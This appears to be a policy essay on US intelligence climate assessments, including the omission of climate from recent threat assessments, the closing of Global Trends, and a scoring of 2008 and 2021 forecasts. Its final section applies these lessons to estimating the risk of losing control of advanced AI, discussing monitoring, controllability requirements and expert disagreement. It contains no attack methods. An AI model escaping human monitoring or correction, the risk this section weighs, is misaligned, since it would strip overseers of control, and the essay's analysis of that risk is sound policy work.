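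The same test is harder to see in the 2026 assessment, which includes Canadian fentanyl although border officers had seized only 77 pounds of it, against more than 11,000 pounds at the Mexican border. The assessment also covers the strain that retiring workers will put on European pension systems, missile numbers in 2035, and a code-breaking quantum computer that no country has yet built. Some of these subjects belong there, but pensions in Italy are a slower and less direct danger to Americans than a drought that sends Hondurans north, and the analysts themselves expected such migration to continue. The introduction also allows for long-term dangers where attention now "may help head off greater threats in the future", which is close to the usual argument for preparing for climate change.

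The agencies used to provide both climate science and their judgment of how foreign governments would cope with climate change. People can get the science elsewhere, but the IPCC does not offer that judgment. If the Director leaves it out of the public assessment, members of Congress can ask for it in a closed session, but the public cannot.

Sikorsky made the opposite case in 2025, and some of her examples are stronger than others. She cited typhoon damage on Guam and destructive waves at Kwajalein, where the United States has military facilities. But commanders can learn about such damage from engineers, and the intelligence agencies had long left direct damage to American bases to others. In her stronger example, she wrote that Russia and China ran disinformation campaigns in Poland and Spain after extreme weather to weaken trust in the authorities. Detecting a hostile state's attempt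 to exploit a disaster it did not cause is ordinary intelligence work, and an analyst who has stopped thinking about floods may look for it too late.

The worst feature of the omission is that nobody can tell why climate was left out. Analysts may have judged the danger small, judged it large but too distant, not considered it, or been ordered to leave it out. Each explanation would call for a different response from Congress. One sentence would have removed the doubt, for example by saying that the assessment excludes environmental trends beyond a year and whether the 2021 judgments still stand. Gabbard could reasonably have cut the page on climate, but she had no good reason to leave out that sentence or to let analysts describe a busier Arctic without giving the cause.

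### Who decided

Gabbard took responsibility for the instruction to focus on critical threats, and ODNI says the National Intelligence Council prepared the text with all the agencies. She told King that the White House received the report when it was complete, at about the same time as the committee. If that is accurate, White House staff did not edit the finished text as they had edited Schoonover's, though an earlier conversation is still possible.

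The assessment takes months to compile, according to CSIS's *What Happened at the Trump Administration's Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?*, and Gabbard had been in office for about six weeks, so the drafters had probably started before she arrived. Without an early draft, outsiders can't know whether analysts wrote a passage on climate that somebody later removed, or never wrote one because they guessed what their new superiors wanted. No one has produced evidence of an explicit order to leave climate out.

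Analysts can stop warning about climate change without being ordered to. Sikorsky told Axios that she feared a "chilling effect", in which officers learn that such warnings are unwelcome and stop offering them. This would be difficult to prove, because there would be no record of the warnings nobody wrote. In 2019, by contrast, reporters and Congress could compare Schoonover's original with the White House's deletions.

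The public record is a little clearer for 2026. Gabbard (2026) said in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that the assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy and conveyed the agencies' views, not her own. Presidents are entitled to decide which questions intelligence officers spend their time on, and they always have. But officers are supposed to use a threat assessment, among other things, to tell a president when the priorities are wrong. If they take its headings from the strategy, they will struggle to warn about a danger that the strategy leaves out.

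### The end of the supporting bodies

The Climate Security Advisory Council expired three weeks before Trump returned to office, on an end date set by Congress. A copy of the law from May 2026, PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3060*, still has the 2024 end date, so Congress had not revived the council by then. *50 U.S.C. § 3060* had required the council's chair to report each year to the intelligence committees on any obstacles to its work and on how well the agencies met policymakers' needs on climate. Had the council lasted another year, its chair would have had to report on 2025. An official serving under Gabbard might not have written frankly, but King could have questioned the chair as well as Gabbard.

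Gabbard ended *Global Trends*, the long-range forecast that ODNI published every four years. Later in 2025 she abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the National Intelligence Council staff that wrote it. The official reason, according to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, is that Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

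In that sentence, ODNI accuses the draft of breaking analytic standards and of running counter to the president's priorities. Breaking the standards would be serious, and ODNI could easily have illustrated it, because ICD 203 lists them one by one. But ODNI gave no examples and did not publish the draft. Running counter to the president's priorities does not breach the standards. ICD 203 requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, and a 20-year forecast that supported every priority of the government in office would be suspicious. The draft may have been poor or slanted, but outsiders can't tell from the evidence ODNI has offered.

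The fact sheet does not mention climate either. Former officials told The New York Times that the climate findings had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Their account is plausible, but the reorganisation reached well beyond climate. Gabbard also cut back a centre that dealt with biological dangers, saying that acting on global health was outside ODNI's core mission. She told the agencies' research arm to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts, and abolished a council of outside advisers, whom ODNI described as partisan appointees. ODNI puts the total cut in its workforce at 40 per cent. Whatever the motive in each case, the losses fell heavily on people who studied slow dangers or dangers without an enemy.

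Eos' *State of the Science* (2026) reports that the administration has also eliminated entire global networks for monitoring the Earth and removed datasets from public websites. Inside Climate News' *U.S. National Security Heads Turn Away from Climate Research as Threats Mount* found that the administration was also scaling back military programmes that assess new climate threats. American analysts can still use the IPCC's global temperature projections, but regional projections, which were already less reliable, will be harder to improve without long records of measurements. Any gap in those records is permanent, because instruments installed later cannot measure the rainfall of 2026.

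Finished documents have been easier to save. *Censorship, Deletion, and Purging of US Defense and Intelligence Assessments*, by Gleick, lists government links that no longer work, including those to most of the annual threat assessments and to the National Intelligence Council's 2016 climate memorandum. Gleick calls the removals sweeping and intentional, though he concedes that web addresses often change. Some of the links would have broken anyway, because a new administration replaces the White House website. He notes that other organisations have kept copies of almost everything on his list.

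### Germany, Australia and Britain

Allied governments used to rely on American work on climate and security. Three have now made their own assessments, which they wrote and released in different ways.

Germany's foreign intelligence service wrote its climate risk assessment with research institutes, and the government published it in February 2025, a month before King questioned Gabbard. (Sikorsky dates it to 2024.) US intelligence had used outside scientists only to supply studies in 2008 and to review its work in 2021. As co-authors, the German institutes had a say in the political conclusions as well as the science. The risk is that researchers who work on climate for a living may be inclined to find that it matters.

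Australia's Office of National Intelligence has also made an assessment, but the government has not released it. Ministers may worry, as Fingar did in 2008, about what vulnerable neighbours would do with a frank judgment that they could not cope. The secrecy has the same drawbacks for the public and outside experts as it had then.

Britain published a delayed security assessment of collapsing ecosystems in January 2026. It covers the loss of forests, species and other natural systems, which overlaps with climate change but is not the same thing. ECIU's *Climate and displacement of people* quotes the British assessment's judgment that the consequences were "likely to include geopolitical instability, economic insecurity, conflict, migration" and more competition between states for resources. That list is about as hard to prove wrong as the six paths to trouble that the National Intelligence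 Council described in 2016.

The Times reported that there is a fuller version, according to which damage to the Congo rainforest and the drying of rivers fed by the Himalayas could drive people to flee to Europe. ECIU, a British research group, points out that nobody can tell what evidence supports this while the full text is unpublished. If The Times is right, British ministers released the general conclusions but withheld the names of the places, as American officials had done in 2008.

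### Which arrangements held

| Work | What protected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US annual threat assessment | A law that requires a yearly report but leaves the topics to the Director | The report continued without climate change |
| Climate Security Advisory Council | A law with an end date | Congress let it expire |
| *Global Trends* | A permanent staff under the Director | The Director rejected the draft and abolished the staff |
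| German assessment | Outside co-authors and prompt publication | The public can read it |
| Australian assessment | Secrecy | The government still has not released it |
| British assessment | Publication, after a delay | The public can read a version that is reportedly incomplete |

None of the American arrangements guaranteed what future work would cover. Coats included climate change in the 2019 annual assessment and Gabbard left it out in 2025, though the agencies followed much the same procedure both years. After 2020 passed without a report, Congress made the assessment compulsory every year but did not require it to cover climate. Legislators could require a climate section, but they would then get one every year even if the analysts had nothing to add, and a hostile Director could cut it to a sentence.

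Publication has protected completed work. Gabbard couldn't withdraw the last *Global Trends*, though she could stop the next one, and the 2021 estimate is still available. The German government released its assessment in the month of a federal election, so the winner would inherit a document that was already public.

Shared authorship might protect the next assessment as well. If a future German government told its intelligence service to stop working on climate, the institutes would keep their data, methods and experience from the first assessment, and could publish an update on their own. They would lose access to the service's secret information about foreign governments, which would weaken the political half of the work most, but readers would at least know who had withdrawn. No German government has yet wanted to end the arrangement, so this protection is untested.

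## How the 2008 and 2021 judgments look in 2026

The agencies finished their first climate assessment in 2008 and their estimate in 2021, so some of their judgments can now be checked. The table scores four statements from each document. The sample favours statements that have a date or a number, or that later events bear on, so the share that came out right does not measure either document's overall accuracy. The 2008 wording is from Fingar's public statement.

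The main yardstick for temperature and sea level is *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), a yearly update that follows the IPCC's methods.

| Judgment | Where the agencies got it | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008: about half a degree of warming over two decades | IPCC report of 2007 | Warming of about 0.27°C a decade | Right, with two years to run |
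| 2008: sea-level rise of no more than 75 mm by 2030 | Probably the same report | About 60 mm since 2008, or 100 mm since 1996 | Wrong: too low |
| 2008: some African rain-fed yields down by up to 50% by 2020 | IPCC, which relied on a policy paper about North Africa | No general collapse | Too vague to score, and badly sourced |
| 2008: climate change alone unlikely to make any state fail by 2030 | Their own judgment, with outside specialists | No clear case | Too vague to score |
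| 2021: 1.5°C of warming around 2030 | Modelling by the US ocean and atmosphere agency | 1.37°C in 2025 | Too early, but on course |
| 2021: electric vehicles at 7% of the world fleet by 2030 | International Energy Agency | About 5% of cars at the end of 2025 | Wrong: too low, unless sales collapse |
| 2021: growing risk that one country tries solar geoengineering alone | Their own judgment | No known large-scale attempt | Too vague to score |
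| 2021: more tension over shared rivers, with Pakistan and India among the places at risk | Their own judgment, with UN and World Bank figures | India suspended its river treaty with Pakistan in 2025 | Too vague to score; climate's part unproven |

### Temperature and sea level

Half a degree of warming was a good forecast. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity warmed the world by 0.27°C a decade between 2016 and 2025, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. At that rate, the world would warm by 0.54°C in 20 years. Fingar told Congress that temperatures had risen by 0.13°C a decade between 1955 and 2005, and extending that trend would have given only about a quarter of a degree over the same length of time. The IPCC correctly expected faster warming, so the agencies gained something by borrowing from it.

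The forecast is harder to score because a footnote sets the baseline as the average for 1980 to 1999, although the sentence itself is about "the next two decades". If the half degree counts from the middle of that reference period, about 1990, the world had already warmed that much before 2020 and the forecast was far too low. More likely, the half degree referred to warming over the two decades after the forecast, because the IPCC had projected about 0.2 degrees a decade for the period after 2007.

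The sea-level figure fails whether the rise is counted from the reference period or from 2008. The sea rose by about 100 millimetres between 1996, which is inside the reference period, and 2025. That total adds the rise calculated from Forster and colleagues' rate for 1996 to 2015 to the 35 millimetres that Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* gives for the following decade. The rise since 2008 was about 60 millimetres by 2025, and it will pass 75 millimetres in 2028 or 2029 if the sea keeps rising at its recent rate of 3.8 millimetres a year.

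The analysts could have caught this without a climate scientist. One page earlier, Fingar's statement gives a rise of about 3 millimetres a year since 1993. At that pace the sea would rise 111 millimetres between 1993 and 2030, and 66 millimetres between 2008 and 2030. The ceiling of 75 millimetres therefore contradicts the statement's own data if counted from 1993, and leaves almost no room for the rise to speed up if counted from 2008. Fingar said the agencies could not judge the quality of the science, which was true of climate models, but this check required only multiplication.

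In 2021 the analysts may have erred in the other direction. In an annex, the National Intelligence Council wrote that models showed melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica raising the sea "by upwards of a quarter meter by 2040" if emissions stayed high, but it gave no starting year. If the rise is measured from 2021, the sea would have to rise by 13 millimetres a year, more than three times the recent rate. The sea had already risen by about 230 millimetres between 1901 and 2025. Federal scientists had reviewed the scientific content, but the annex still lacked a baseline.

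The estimate's date for 1.5 degrees looks sound. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 degrees in 2025, and Forster and colleagues expect it to reach 1.5 around 2030. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, expects the 20-year average to reach 1.5 degrees slightly sooner, between 2026 and 2029. By extending recent trends, he puts 2 degrees between 2043 and 2047, a little before the estimate's "around mid-century" but after its 2040 horizon.

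The analysts did not say which measure of warming they meant, though. The single year 2024 was already about 1.5 degrees warmer than pre-industrial times. The IPCC uses a 20-year average centered on the year in question, so nobody will be able to confirm that warming crossed 1.5 degrees in 2030 until about 2040. The analysts' starting point was also old. They wrote that warming stood at 1.1 degrees "now", which matches the IPCC's average for 2011 to 2020. If that figure described 2021, the world had to warm by 0.4 degrees in nine years, much faster than the measured trend. Counting from the middle of that decade allows about 15 years, which is close to the measured trend.

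November 2026 was 2.05 degrees warmer than pre-industrial times in the first dataset released, and no earlier month in that record had reached 2 degrees. Scripps News' *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal, it hit levels* (2026) reported that such warmth came seven or eight years earlier than many climate models had projected. This is weak evidence against the 2021 projection, just as a cool month during a La Niña would be weak evidence that warming had stopped. A very strong El Niño, probably the strongest on record, was heating the Pacific, and Hausfather puts the month about 0.6 degrees above the long-term trend. He notes that other datasets may show it just below 2 degrees.

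### Where the African yield figure came from

The African yield figure is the only one of the eight whose date has already passed, and it has the weakest source. In 2003 Ali Agoumi, a Moroccan researcher, wrote a short policy paper, which was not peer-reviewed, on how climate change might affect Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Its list of risks included a shortfall of up to 50 per cent in rain-fed yields between 2000 and 2020.

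The IPCC's 2007 chapter on Africa repeated the figure and cited Agoumi. The report's summary for policymakers, which far more people read, said that yields in "some countries" could fall by up to half by 2020. In his statement to Congress, Fingar applied the figure to "some rainfall dependant crops" and put it directly after a sentence on the Sahel, West Africa and southern Africa. A member of Congress would naturally have thought it referred to countries such as Niger or Zambia, but the original paper was about three countries on the Mediterranean.

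This happened without anyone inventing anything, as each writer shortened the previous writer's sentence and dropped a qualification. The Council had chosen the IPCC report because the US government had reviewed it and scientists around the world respected it, which were good reasons to trust the report as a whole. But the warming projection and the yield figure looked equally solid in the summary, even though many models and long temperature records supported the projection and only one line in one paper supported the yield figure. An analyst who followed the citation back to Agoumi could have seen the difference in an afternoon. Intelligence officers routinely trace an agent's report back to its source, but the CIA had also skipped this step in 1974, when it relied on Reid Bryson.

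African farming did not collapse by 2020, but Fingar did not say it would. "Up to 50 percent" covers any loss up to half, and "could" allows for none. A rain-fed harvest can also fall by half in one dry year and then recover, and Fingar did not specify whether he meant a temporary or a lasting loss. So although the evidence for the figure was poor, nobody could prove it wrong. Removing it would not have changed the broader judgment about sub-Saharan Africa, which also rested on poverty, weak governments and dependence on farming.

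### Electric vehicles

The Council's analysts credited their 7 per cent figure to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2021* (2021) projected 145 million electric vehicles in 2030, or 7 per cent of the road fleet, excluding two- and three-wheelers. The analysts also wrote that the number of electric vehicles would grow twentyfold. The IEA's *Prospects for electric vehicle deployment* gives 11 million vehicles for 2020, which implies only thirteenfold growth, so the analysts may have used an older edition.

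Either way, the projection was too low. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, one in four new cars sold in 2025 was electric, and by the end of that year so were about 5 per cent of all the world's cars. pv magazine Australia's *Nearly 30% of cars sold in 2026 to be electric* puts the electric fleet at nearly 80 million. The IEA had expected the fleet to grow by almost 30 per cent a year, but it grew by nearly 50 per cent a year. If people keep buying 20 million electric cars a year, as they did in 2025, and scrap few old ones, there will be about 180 million by the end of 2030.

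Forecasters had to keep raising their figure for 2030. A later IEA outlook put it at 200 million, another at about 240 million, and the IEA's *Outlook for electric mobility* (2025) at 250 million.

The IEA warns that its scenarios are not predictions. The analysts used one based on policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and they noted this condition with the words "under current policies". But they did not add a forecast of their own, so officials who needed to know how many electric vehicles to expect got only an estimate of how many there would be if governments announced nothing new. The same assumption can also make a projection too high. In 2024 the IEA's scenario put electric cars at more than half of American sales in 2030. A year later, after a new administration had begun to withdraw support, the figure for cars and vans was about 20 per cent.

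The agencies were more confident in their judgments about the energy transition for the years before 2030 than for the years after, but the surprise with cars came in that earlier period. Their argument that energy systems change slowly holds better for power stations than for cars, because people replace cars sooner.

This error did not undermine the larger judgment that the world was cutting emissions too slowly to stay below 1.5 degrees. Forster and colleagues put greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at a record 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The IEA says electric vehicles saved about 1.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, but it expects road transport to still use about 44 million barrels a day in 2030.

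### State failure, geoengineering and the Indus

Governments have fallen since 2008, including Libya's in 2011, to a rebellion with foreign air support, and Afghanistan's in 2021, to the Taliban as American troops left. Climate change alone destroyed neither state. The 2008 judgment has held up, but the word "alone" nearly guaranteed that it would. The agencies earn little credit for being right, because someone who knew nothing about climate change would have made the same prediction.

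The judgment on geoengineering has not really been tested, because no government is known to have tried to cool the planet on a large scale. In 2022 an American entrepreneur in Mexico released two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, and the Mexican government announced a few months later that it would ban such experiments. The episode fits the Council's reasoning, which warned that private actors might try geoengineering and that other countries would object, but it is poor evidence about what a state will do. The risk may well have grown since 2021 as warming has moved closer to 1.5 degrees, but nobody can measure the growth because the analysts gave no figure for the risk in 2021.

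The Indus is the case most likely to mislead, because the estimate looks like a success if judged by headlines. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the basin's rivers between the two countries. The National Intelligence Council had listed Pakistan's dependence on rivers that flow through India among its examples of high risk, and tension over those rivers clearly rose.

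But the Council had expected more variable weather to raise tension by making water supplies less secure. India suspended the treaty because of an attack, and would probably have done so even without global warming. The analysts deserve credit for identifying a river that mattered, but the suspension doesn't support their explanation.

Climate may still have played a smaller part in the suspension. India had asked to renegotiate the treaty before the attack, and in 2024 its reasons included the need for more clean energy. If that influenced the decision, the influence came from climate policy rather than drought, which is closer to the estimate's first key judgment than to its second. Warming could also make the suspension more dangerous, because Pakistan's flood warnings use Indian river data, and any gap in that data does more harm when rain is heavier.

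### Which part did best, and why much of it has no score

The temperature forecasts did best, with one right and the other on course. They depend on much the same science, though, so they are not really independent successes. The sea-level and yield figures show that analysts can still go wrong when they borrow from science, either by leaving the baseline unclear or by trusting a weak source. The one forecast about technology was clearly too low. The three judgments about the behaviour of governments, the agencies' own speciality, cannot be graded. None has failed, but it is hard to say what would have counted as failure.

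The judgments are hard to check largely because of their wording. In 2008 Fingar told Congress that climate change "could threaten domestic stability in some states, potentially contributing to" conflict. This sentence gives no probability, names no states, and doesn't commit the agencies to saying that climate will contribute to conflict, so it would be true even if every country stayed calm until 2030.

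In 2021 the analysts judged that the physical effects were "likely to exacerbate" disputes between states. On the agencies' scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. But checking whether warming has exacerbated a dispute requires a comparison with a world that had not warmed, which nobody can observe. Climate scientists can use models to estimate how much rain would have fallen in that world, but nobody has a comparable model of how India and Pakistan would have behaved, and the research on climate and conflict is too unsettled to supply one.

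A sentence that nothing could contradict shouldn't count towards the agencies' record, but there can be good reasons to include it. Estimates are meant to explain as well as forecast, and it helps an official to know how many shared river basins have no joint agreement. Agencies that must agree on every line will also find it easier to accept "could" than "30 per cent". Uncertainty doesn't justify vagueness, though, because a forecaster who is very unsure can still say 30 per cent and mean it.

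Some of the more testable 2021 statements about the effects of climate change came from outside scientists. For example, the National Intelligence Council wrote that no Pacific island nation would disappear by 2040, but that waves would flood about 20 per cent of these nations' land every year.

### One judgment rewritten as a forecast

Geoengineering is among the easier judgments to repair, because a government either releases the particles or it doesn't, and a scorer need not work out why. The analysts wrote of "a growing risk that a country would unilaterally test and possibly deploy" the technology. A version that people could score might read as follows, with percentages invented for illustration:

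> There is a 2 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2030, a national government will put at least 100,000 tonnes of reflective particles, or of gases that form them, into the stratosphere in a 12-month period without prior approval from the UN General Assembly or a treaty body. The chance rises to 10 per cent by 31 December 2040. The forecast comes true if the government admits the release, or if scientific agencies in at least two other countries measure it and publish their results.

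The forecast has two dates because showing that a risk is "growing" takes at least two numbers. The tonnage requirement excludes very small efforts, such as one person with a balloon, and the clause about approval defines "unilaterally". The second half of the test is included because the Council thought a country might act covertly and would then be unlikely to admit it.

A common way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and what happened:

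score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 10 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if no government has done this by the end of 2040, and 0.81 if one has. A single result proves little, because an event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. If analysts made 50 separate forecasts at 10 per cent, about five of the events should happen. If 15 did, the analysts would have good reason to think they were underrating such risks.

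The analysts could also forecast an earlier and more likely event, so that they learn something before 2040. For example, they might give a 30 per cent chance that a government will carry out or pay for an outdoor release of at least one tonne by the end of 2028. The result would show whether governments were moving in that direction, though it would not settle the larger question.

Some analysts will resist giving an exact percentage because it can make a guess look more precise than it is. They could instead use the agencies' own scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. With the same test attached, "very unlikely by the end of 2040" is specific enough to score.

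## Which lessons carry over to assessing advanced AI

US intelligence agencies have published no estimate of how advanced AI could cause harm without anyone intending it. Presidents and members of Congress have asked them about AI, but mostly about what rivals might do with it. If someone asks for an estimate of the risk of losing control of AI, the climate documents will be an obvious model, but copying some parts of them would be a mistake.

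### What the agencies have said so far

The annual threat assessment of March 2026 has about a page on AI. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), AI is far more prominent there than in the previous two assessments, mostly as something that strengthens other threats. In 2024 the analysts worried about new chemical weapons and about authoritarian governments using AI for fake content and surveillance. In 2025 they focused on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. The 2026 text again covers China's plan and adds the use of AI to choose targets in recent wars, but has nothing substantial on disinformation or election interference.

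Two sentences in the AI section deal with control. In the first, ODNI (2026) wrote that it was essential to "make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the second, it wrote that certain applications needed careful engineering to "mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deployed them widely. The second sentence follows a list of military and intelligence applications, such as targeting, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles, so it is mainly about tools that governments choose to use.

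Neither sentence has a probability, a confidence level or any supporting evidence. Both advise people on what to do, which intelligence analysts normally leave to others, rather than judging how likely people are to fail. ODNI opened the chapter on technology by warning of new risks that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset", but the public text doesn't contain that analysis.

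Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, went a little further when she presented the assessment to the House Intelligence Committee. She said people had to stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Taken literally, this includes loss of control, but she may have been thinking of foreign weapons, since her other remarks on AI were about China, cyberattacks and the battlefield.

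Intelligence agencies are much more specific about hostile actors' use of AI, and have attached a probability or a date to their judgments. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors wanted but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (2026) reported that an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June 2026 that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses were only months away.

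In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, Klippenstein (2026), a journalist who covers national security, notes that the threat assessment doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction. In his reading, the American agencies see AI as something that magnifies existing dangers, and he thinks they have it about right. He also cites a Department of Homeland Security assessment that lists five problems with AI, all caused by people, from deepfakes to tampering with a model's safety controls.

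His argument infers too much from the threat assessment's omission of loss of control. The assessment mainly covers the coming year and the threats ODNI considers most direct. It also omits climate change, which all 18 agencies had treated as a growing danger in 2021. Readers therefore can't tell whether the analysts considered loss of control and thought it remote, or never considered it.

### Who has the job of looking at accidents

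In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security that named accidents as a risk alongside deliberate misuse. It told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test new models, with their developers' consent, for dangers that included "system autonomy". The institute had to test at least two leading models before their release, check whether they could carry out malicious behaviour on their own, and report to the president every year. ODNI's main task was to identify foreign threats to American AI companies and their suppliers. It also had to support AI safety research, but the memorandum did not ask it to judge how likely an accident was.

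President Trump replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize "foreign AI technologies" and foreign uses and policies that threaten the United States. The new memorandum is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. It requires AI systems in the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. These rules are sensible for a buyer, but they don't cover systems the government hasn't bought, and they don't require anyone to estimate how often such controls fail. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may go further.

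One clause shows how differently people can understand control. Trump told the agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A commander would not want a supplier to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. But if the system itself misbehaved, the developer might be best able to stop it, and the agencies would have to be sure they could stop it without the developer.

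Most of the proposals in Congress concern regulators. In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three major bills and drafts, none of them yet law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. Containment rules would bear directly on loss of control, but they would regulate companies rather than produce an intelligence judgment.

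The intelligence committees have more say over what the agencies study. In July 2026 the House committee approved a 2027 authorisation bill whose priorities include AI, open-source intelligence and counterintelligence, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). In 2007 the House used the same kind of bill to ask for a climate estimate, so members who want an estimate on AI accidents have a precedent.

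The same committee has, perhaps unintentionally, made an argument that supports such a request. It warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the September 11 attacks, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). But the members' letter that opens the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) lists the possible sources of danger as terrorists, adversary nations, malign cyber actors and criminal organisations, a list that does not cover laboratory accidents.

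Others prefer the focus on adversaries. The National Interest (2026) gave the 2026 threat assessment a strong grade for concentrating on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Similarly, Bill Gates thought that AI "getting out of control" was still years away and that the immediate worry was "bad people" using today's systems, according to Digital Journal's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026). He may be right about the order, but that isn't a reason for analysts to wait. An estimate is supposed to arrive before the event, and the 2008 climate assessment looked 22 years ahead.

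### Where the climate model fits

The 2021 estimate is the better of the two climate documents to test against AI, because its authors published their method.

| | Climate in 2021 | Advanced AI in late 2026 | The climate precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific baseline | IPCC reports that the US government had accepted | An international report by experts who disagree about the main danger | Needs changing |
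| Pace | Warming of about a quarter of a degree a decade | Forecasts that move by a year or more at a time | Fails |
| Evidence | Mostly public | Much of it inside companies | Helps, if analysts follow MEDEA |
| Location | The American homeland left out | Leading developers in the United States | Fails |
| Intent | None in the climate itself | Misuse, accidents and perhaps systems with aims of their own | Helps with accidents only |
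| Extreme views | Small minorities at both ends | Large groups of experts far apart | Fails |

The climate precedent is more useful for assessing AI than the table suggests, although four of the six rows count wholly or partly against it. US intelligence agencies were assessing climate change before the 2021 estimate, and some of those earlier episodes are better precedents for AI.

### A baseline that experts dispute

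The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's reports. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. Like the IPCC's reports, it reviews existing research. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while Bengio and his colleagues decide what their report says.

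The International AI Safety Report divides the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Intelligence analysts could borrow a lot from its account of what current systems can do, but it would help them much less in judging how likely loss of control is. The first edition, published in January 2025, reports that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest chance but thought it serious enough to deserve attention.

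Climate scientists also disagree, but they can state the limits of their disagreement. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range for warming, and intelligence analysts used the middle of that range to assess the effects on harvests and governments. Analysts assessing advanced AI have no meaningful midpoint to use when expert judgments range from "implausible" to "likely".

The AI report also gives analysts less political protection than the IPCC's findings did. The US government had accepted those findings before the 2008 assessment, but *Time* reported in February 2026 that the government had declined to back the second AI Safety Report. An analyst who relied on that report could expect the objection that it was not the government's view, which is one of the reasons the White House gave for blocking Rod Schoonover's testimony in 2019.

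The climate debate of the 1970s, when experts disagreed about whether the world would warm or cool, is the closer parallel to AI. The National Defense University surveyed a panel of climatologists and published how their answers divided. Analysts writing an AI estimate could likewise report the spread of expert opinion, along with the reasons for it.

Choosing the panel is difficult in AI because people don't agree on who the experts are. Security engineers tend to see familiar problems. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes some who think people can test and largely control language models with established methods. Forecasters who study AI research are often much more worried. If a panel had eight members from one group and three from the other, its estimate would mostly reflect who was invited.

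Financial interests make this harder. Klippenstein recalls that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023 of spreading fear to win rules that would shut out competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, called the idea of human extinction through AI "massively, colossally dumb". Klippenstein points out that both men favour openly available models, which strict licensing would hurt, so they have interests too. Few IPCC authors stood to gain or lose a fortune from their findings. Analysts who convene an AI panel should publish each member's employer and financial holdings, and check whether members' answers correlate with those interests.

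### Forecasts that change while the analysts are writing

Climate projections go out of date slowly. The world is warming by 0.27°C a decade, so an analyst using a three-year-old baseline would be wrong by about 0.08°C.

AI can change a great deal in three years. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters who contributed to it now expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one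 company. Other forecasters moved in the same direction, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

The 2021 climate estimate took almost nine months from the president's order to the Director's signature. At that speed, a team that began an AI estimate on 1 February 2026 would have finished in late October, about two weeks before the AI Futures Project changed its view. The agencies' 2021 figure for electric vehicles, which came from a borrowed forecast, was too low within five years, even though cars change much more slowly than software.

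Other researchers think the effects will come more slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the AI Futures update. They agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend less on the technology than on people and organisations, which take time to change. They also see a widening gap between AI's very strong performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

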